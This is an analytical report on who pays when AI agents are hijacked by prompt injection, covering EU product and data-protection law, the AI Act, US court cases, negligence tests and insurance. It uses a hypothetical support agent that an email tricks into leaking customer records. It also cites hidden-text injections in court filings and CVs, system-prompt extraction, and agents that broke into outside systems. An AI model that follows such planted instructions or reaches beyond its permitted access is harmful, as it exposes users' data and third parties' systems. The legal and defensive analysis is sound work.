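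Doubling the cap to 24 months' fees would raise the shop's maximum recovery from 3% to 6% of its loss, while a fixed cap of €1 million would raise it to 50%. But a higher cap doesn't help if the attack breaches no promise, so a customer should first negotiate what the provider promises. It could ask the provider to keep named safeguards running, report known injection flaws within a set time and supply its logs after an incident. The provider can keep all of these promises, but it couldn't honestly promise that no injection would ever succeed.

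The customer's own indemnity matters as much. A large buyer could ask for a cap on it, or for an exception where the provider's model or safeguards contributed to the loss. The household-goods shop, at €5,000 a month, probably has too little leverage to get either. It can reduce its possible loss more reliably by limiting what its agent can reach.

### Insurance for the remainder

The shop must pay whatever the provider doesn't, either from its own funds or through insurance. Some insurers sell cover written for AI, but others have begun to exclude AI-related losses from general business policies, so the shop can't assume that an older policy will cover them.

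The policy's wording matters because an injection differs from an ordinary break-in. A policy might cover losses from "unauthorised access" to a computer system, but in the shop's case an authorised agent sent the records with an authorised tool, so the insurer could argue that nobody gained access without permission. A fraud policy might pay only if the attacker deceived an employee, and this attacker deceived only a model. The shop should ask for written confirmation that the policy covers harm its own agent causes after reading hostile text.

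The shop should also check whether its policy covers notifying shoppers, investigating the theft, defending lawsuits and replacing lost sales, since a policy may cover some of these and not others. The policy may also not fully cover the shop's promise to reimburse its provider, because liability policies often restrict cover for obligations that a business took on by contract.

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. Here the insurer, like the shop, would have to prove a breach and could then recover no more than €60,000. The premium therefore has to cover nearly the whole expected loss. Like the provider, insurers also face the risk that the same attack will hit many customers at once, which gives them a reason to limit how much they cover on any one model.

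## What statutes and courts say about liability

A liability cap binds the companies that agreed to it. The shoppers whose records the support agent sent to a stranger have no contract with the model's provider, so any claim they bring against the provider depends on statutes and court decisions. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software much more clearly than the old ones, but they exclude the loss these shoppers are most likely to suffer. In North America, one tribunal has made a company pay for what its chatbot told a customer. As of early December 2026, no known judgment or settlement decides who pays after a successful prompt injection.

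### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The developer of an AI system is its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells someone else's system under its own name or develops one for its own use. The household-goods shop is therefore probably the manufacturer of its support agent, and the provider is the manufacturer of a component, the model. If both are liable, an injured person can claim the full amount from either.

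The start date is hard to apply to models because they change often. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so the 1985 rules should apply to those versions. An update that substantially modifies a product, for example by creating a new hazard, brings it under the new rules. Courts will have to decide which changes to a hosted model count as substantial modifications.

### When a vulnerability is a defect

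A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what one unusually trusting or well-informed buyer expects. They also consider the product's foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products on it, and any applicable cybersecurity requirements. The recitals, which explain the Directive's articles, confirm that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

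A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence fails if the defect lies in software still under the manufacturer's control, which includes software it can update, such as a model it runs on its own servers. The manufacturer is also liable if the product was unsafe because it lacked a necessary security update, unless the owner failed to install one. However, a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so the release of Opus 5 didn't by itself make Opus 4.8 defective.

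The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a burglar opens a defective electronic lock, the lock's manufacturer can't reduce the compensation it owes because the burglar was also responsible. The same rule would apply if someone exploited a defective AI agent with a hostile email. But the injured person's own negligence can reduce the claim.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence is unlikely to cover prompt injection in general, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published research on it. If the defect is the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, anyone could have discovered it without finding the particular text that worked, so a provider would gain little by arguing that the text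 was new. Member states may withdraw this defence for some kinds of product.

The provider's best defence is probably that the defect came from the design of the whole product. A component's manufacturer isn't liable if it proves this. The provider would point out that the shop built an order tool that could open every customer's record and a mail tool that could write to anyone.

### Whose losses count

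Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they used it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that they did not use for work.

The shop is a company, so it can't recover any of its €2 million loss this way. Most of the shoppers can't either. Under the European Union's recitals, destroying data is distinct from leaking it, and a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. A shopper whose address reached a stranger has suffered a privacy infringement, so she would have a claim only if the leak led to a listed harm, such as an assault or a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

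The Directive also wouldn't help a customer whose hijacked personal agent paid a thief, although other laws might. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses.

The new rules fit other attacks better. Google found web pages with text meant to make assistants delete a user's files, and SafeBreach controlled smart home devices through Gemini. If an injection destroyed a user's family photographs or turned on a heater that burned down their kitchen, the Directive would cover that kind of harm.

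She would still have to prove the defect, the damage, and that one caused the other, but the Directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or causal link that she shows is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The provider can rebut either presumption.

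Contract terms can't limit such a claim, but they may limit what the shop and the provider can later recover from each other. A shop that compensated an injured person could therefore have its claim against the provider capped.

### What the shoppers can claim under data-protection law

The shoppers' main claim for the leak itself is under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The shop is the *controller*, which decides why and how to use their data. The provider is normally a *processor*, which handles the data on the shop's behalf. Article 32 requires both to take security measures appropriate to the risk, given the available technology and its cost. Under Article 82, anyone harmed by an infringement of the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress.

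In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had taken personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. The court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. A controller can't avoid paying merely because criminals caused the leak. A well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage, though the claimant has to prove it.

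This helps the shoppers considerably, because they don't need to know how the hostile email deceived the model. The shop would have to explain why one message from a stranger could lead the agent to other customers' records. It could show that it chose a robust model and turned on the available safeguards, but it would have more trouble justifying an order tool without limits.

A claim against the provider is harder. As a processor, the provider is liable only if it breached its own duties under the regulation or went against the controller's lawful instructions. The shoppers could argue that it went against those instructions when its model followed the thief's instructions instead of the system prompt. The provider would answer, as it would to a contract claim, that the shop's own software sent the records. No court is known to have ruled on this question.

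Individual awards may be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for losing control of personal data in a leak from Facebook. At that rate, claims by 10,000 shoppers would cost the shop €1 million. A regulator could also fine the shop for inadequate security, up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Leaks must also be reported. *Update 46 who is actually accountable*, from secureagentics, gives the example of a support agent that emails a customer's medical history to a stranger because of a prompt injection. The company that deployed the agent is the controller, so it has to report the breach under Article 33.

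| Who suffers the loss | Main claim in the EU | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper whose address leaked | GDPR, against the shop; against the provider only if it breached a processor's duties | An infringement, damage such as well-founded fear, and a link between them; the shop must prove its security was adequate |
| Shopper who became ill or was injured after the leak | GDPR, as above; also product liability, against the shop or the provider | For product liability: a defect, the harm, and a causal link, but no carelessness |
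| Person whose assistant deleted private files | Product liability, against the assistant's provider | A defect, a loss such as the cost of recovery, and a causal link |
| Person whose agent paid a thief | Contract, payment or national liability law | Depends on the law; a product defect alone is not enough |
| The shop | Contract or national liability law, against the provider | Usually a broken promise or carelessness; the contract may cap the amount |

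### Security duties under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's AI Act sets security duties but doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. A breach can still help them claim under the Product Liability Directive, because courts applying it presume that a product was defective if it failed a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy such systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the systems, keep their logs and assign competent people to oversee them. The high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants, but a shop's ordinary AI support agent probably falls outside it. The shop must still tell shoppers that they are dealing with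 an AI system, unless this is obvious.

These high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

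Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing a "systemic risk". Their providers must carry out adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against threats such as theft. These duties began in August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement role a year later (HaystackID, *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*). By October 2026 the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over intrusions by their agents, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

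The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. The Act probably covers a browser extension such as Claude for Chrome. It may not cover a model that customers reach only through an online service, unless the model is part of a product that depends on it.

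The duty would not have made Microsoft disclose EchoLeak sooner, because the company knew of no criminal use. A vulnerability that only researchers have exploited doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline, however serious it is.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped victims prove that a company's carelessness with AI had caused them harm, partly by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems. This could have helped them recover losses that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

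The European Parliament was still arguing about it in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members wanted liability rules for AI companies, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Kokalari's answer doesn't deal with compensation, since a fine under the AI Act doesn't go to the person who was harmed. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that supply a system with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

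Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's ordinary liability rules. A shop in Lyon and one in Munich could suffer the same theft through the same model but face different burdens of proof.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares to a relative's funeral. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024 and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

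Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* treats the case as a sign that blaming the AI won't work as a defence.

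The case involved no attacker, and the tribunal didn't consider whether the chatbot's supplier should pay. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Its reasoning would still help an honest shopper if a hostile message had made the shop's agent promise her a refund. It would not help the person who planted the message, because he couldn't claim to have reasonably relied on a promise he had engineered.

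### Workday's screening software

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, after employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. PYMNTS describes the case as a preview of how a supplier could face direct liability alongside its customer.

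The judge reasoned that the employers had allegedly handed over part of their traditional role, deciding which applicants to reject. She did not find that the software discriminated. Her ruling depends on employment laws that make an employer's agents liable, so a shopper whose address leaked would need a different law that also makes agents liable.

Prompt injection could become relevant to such cases. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, by Bush and Gray, two lawyers at Kilpatrick Townsend, cites a study of nearly 200,000 CVs in which about 1% contained hidden text. More than 90% of the hidden texts were invented skills or experience, and the rest were instructions to the software. An applicant who lost a job to someone with a doctored CV might try to sue both the employer and its software supplier. To use the theory in *Mobley*, the applicant would have to show that the manipulation led to unlawful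 discrimination, not just an unfair result.

### California's AB 316 and the federal bills

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else.

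In a California lawsuit over the leaked records, the shop therefore could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. It could blame the attacker or the provider, and the provider could blame the shop's tools. Neither could easily argue that the attack was unforeseeable, given how much industry and government have published about prompt injection.

Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability, but senators introduced two bills on the subject in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress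 passes them first.

Until Congress acts, most claims depend on state law, which varies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that American product liability law developed around physical goods and does not fit software agents well. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, leaving businesses to rely on their contracts. This would make it harder for an American shop to get around its provider's liability cap by suing for negligence.

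### Court cases about prompt injection

In the known decisions on prompt injection, courts have punished people who attempted it. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe what appears to be the first American case. Matthew Elliott, representing himself in Connecticut, put white text on a white background in his court filings, telling any AI system that read them to agree with him. Judge Walter Spader noticed the odd gaps while reading the filings on paper and withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically in August 2026. The court didn't use AI to review filings, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), so the attack could not have worked.

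A Brazilian labour court had fined two lawyers about $16,500 in May for hiding a similar instruction. That court did use an AI tool, which detected the hidden text and blocked it. The court held that the lawyers had breached their duties as soon as they inserted the instruction, whether or not it worked. Neither attack succeeded, so neither court had to decide who would pay for any resulting loss.

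A third case concerns extraction of a system prompt. OpenEvidence, a medical information company, sued its competitor Doximity in Massachusetts in June 2025, alleging that Doximity had used prompt injection to obtain trade secrets, including the hidden instructions in OpenEvidence's product. Doximity replied that the information couldn't be secret if, as OpenEvidence alleged, any member of the public could get it by asking. OpenEvidence then dropped the trade secret claim and relied on other grounds. When Bush and Gray wrote, the case was on hold for mediation, so no court had ruled on the argument.

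Bush and Gray think courts would probably treat such extraction as an improper way to obtain a secret. They cite a 1970 case in which the court found it improper to photograph a chemical plant under construction from the air, even though the photographers had not trespassed. The comparison is reasonable for a well-protected secret, but a company can claim trade secret protection only if it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. OWASP has long told developers not to rely on system prompts to keep secrets, and outsiders publish Anthropic's within hours. A court could well doubt that a company that put valuable secrets in a system prompt had taken reasonable measures to protect them.

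Other lawsuits concern agents that nobody had hijacked. In September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general also sued on November 16. He alleges that unsafe tests let agents reach outside systems, and seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). A ruling in either case could clarify a developer's duties, but OpenAI was running the agents itself in both, whereas the provider of the shop's agent would argue that its customer was in charge.

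In August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Perplexity does not itself access Amazon's computers, under the main federal law against hacking, when the AI agent in its Comet browser shops there for a user. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the court urged caution about extending that law to new technologies. The decision concerned agents that were doing what their users wanted, so it doesn't settle whether someone who hijacks an agent with an email has accessed its owner's computers, or who must compensate the owner.

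People may have lost money despite the lack of judgments. Many victims may never learn that an injection caused their loss, and arbitration and settlements are often confidential. In a lawsuit over a 2025 breach at the analytics company Mixpanel that exposed details of OpenAI's users, OpenAI asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration, according to Alston & Bird. The shoppers would have a better chance of staying in court because they never accepted OpenAI's terms.

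### Whether a known weakness makes a product defective

Everyone involved knows that language models can follow planted instructions, and no known method prevents this completely. Lawyers on either side of a product liability case can use these facts.

A claimant would first argue that the public expects an assistant summarising someone's mail to work for that person, not for whoever sent the mail. OpenAI's public statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved doesn't necessarily defeat this argument, because under the EU Directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The claimant could add that the provider chose to sell the model with this weakness. Making the provider pay would spread the cost across all its customers instead of leaving it with the few whom attackers hit.

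The provider would reply that people are entitled to expect only as much security as somebody can supply. A good lock isn't defective because a skilled burglar can open it. If any successful injection proved a defect, every language model on the market would be defective, and the law would treat the most robust model the same as the least robust. Attack success rates differ widely between models in the same test, and a rule that ignored the difference would give providers less reason to improve.

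American law has a category for products that nobody can make completely safe. An influential summary of the law from the 1960s gives the example of the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a fatal disease. Such a product isn't defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings, because its benefits justify the risk. Courts have applied this category mainly to medicines. An AI agent that answers a shop's mail about late parcels has a weaker claim to it, partly because employees could do the same work.

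The most useful approach is to assess the whole product and ask whether a safer design was available. Many American courts already require claimants to show a reasonable alternative design, and European courts can consider one when they decide what the public is entitled to expect. No provider can offer a model that never follows planted text, but an order tool with narrower access would have stopped the theft even though the model followed the planted text. On this view, the model's weakness is not a defect by itself, but an agent may well be defective if it lets that weakness expose every customer's record.

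This reading puts more of the risk on whoever designs the finished product. The shop designs the support agent, while the provider designs an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and chooses what it can read and where it can send data. A provider that sells only access to a model would be most exposed to liability if its model were much easier to hijack than comparable ones, or if it had told customers a safeguard was on when it wasn't.

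### Whether using such a model is careless

Carelessness, or *negligence*, depends on what the company did with the knowledge it had. A well-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who considered in 1947 whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

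Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose the shop has a 1% chance each year of losing €2 million, an expected loss of €20,000. Restricting the order tool costs €5,000 and prevents 90% of that loss, or €18,000, so the shop would be careless not to do it. The shop would not be careless if it then decided against rebuilding the agent around a system like CaMeL, if that would remove the remaining €2,000 but cost €30,000 a year in development and unfinished tasks.

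Real cases are harder to judge, because nobody knows the true probability for one shop's agent. But the example shows why using a model with a known weakness isn't always careless. Whether it is careless depends on what the agent can do if someone deceives it and which inexpensive precautions the company didn't take.

Published advice on prompt injection makes the claimant's case easier, because a shop that had ignored it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the theft. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to plan for injections that succeed. Bush and Gray advise businesses to limit an agent's data, tools and outbound channels, and to require confirmation for sensitive actions. They also write that courts and regulators are still defining the standard of care.

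The shop might answer that its competitors run their agents in the same way. That would count in its favour but wouldn't decide the case, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In 1932, Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried radios.

The shop's better argument is that it took the available precautions and the attack succeeded anyway. Neither negligence law nor Article 32 of the GDPR requires perfect security. If the agent could open only the sender's orders and the shop kept logs and responded quickly, a court might well find that the shop had done enough. A shopper harmed by the attack could then have a claim only against the thief.

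Hand's test can also apply to a provider, which can spread the cost of a precaution over many customers. If 1,000 shops each had an expected loss of €20,000 a year, a €1 million improvement that halved the risk would prevent €10 million in losses a year. The provider might save very little, because its contracts cap what it owes each shop, but everyone's losses count under the test. Courts may disagree about the separate question of whether the provider owes a duty of care to its customers' customers.

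The case against a provider would be strongest if the provider had left a specific, repairable flaw open after someone reported it. An example is the simulated-click flaw in Claude for Chrome, which was still there seven weeks after Manifold Security reported it. A provider in that position couldn't argue that the problem had no known solution, or that its customers should have fixed it themselves.
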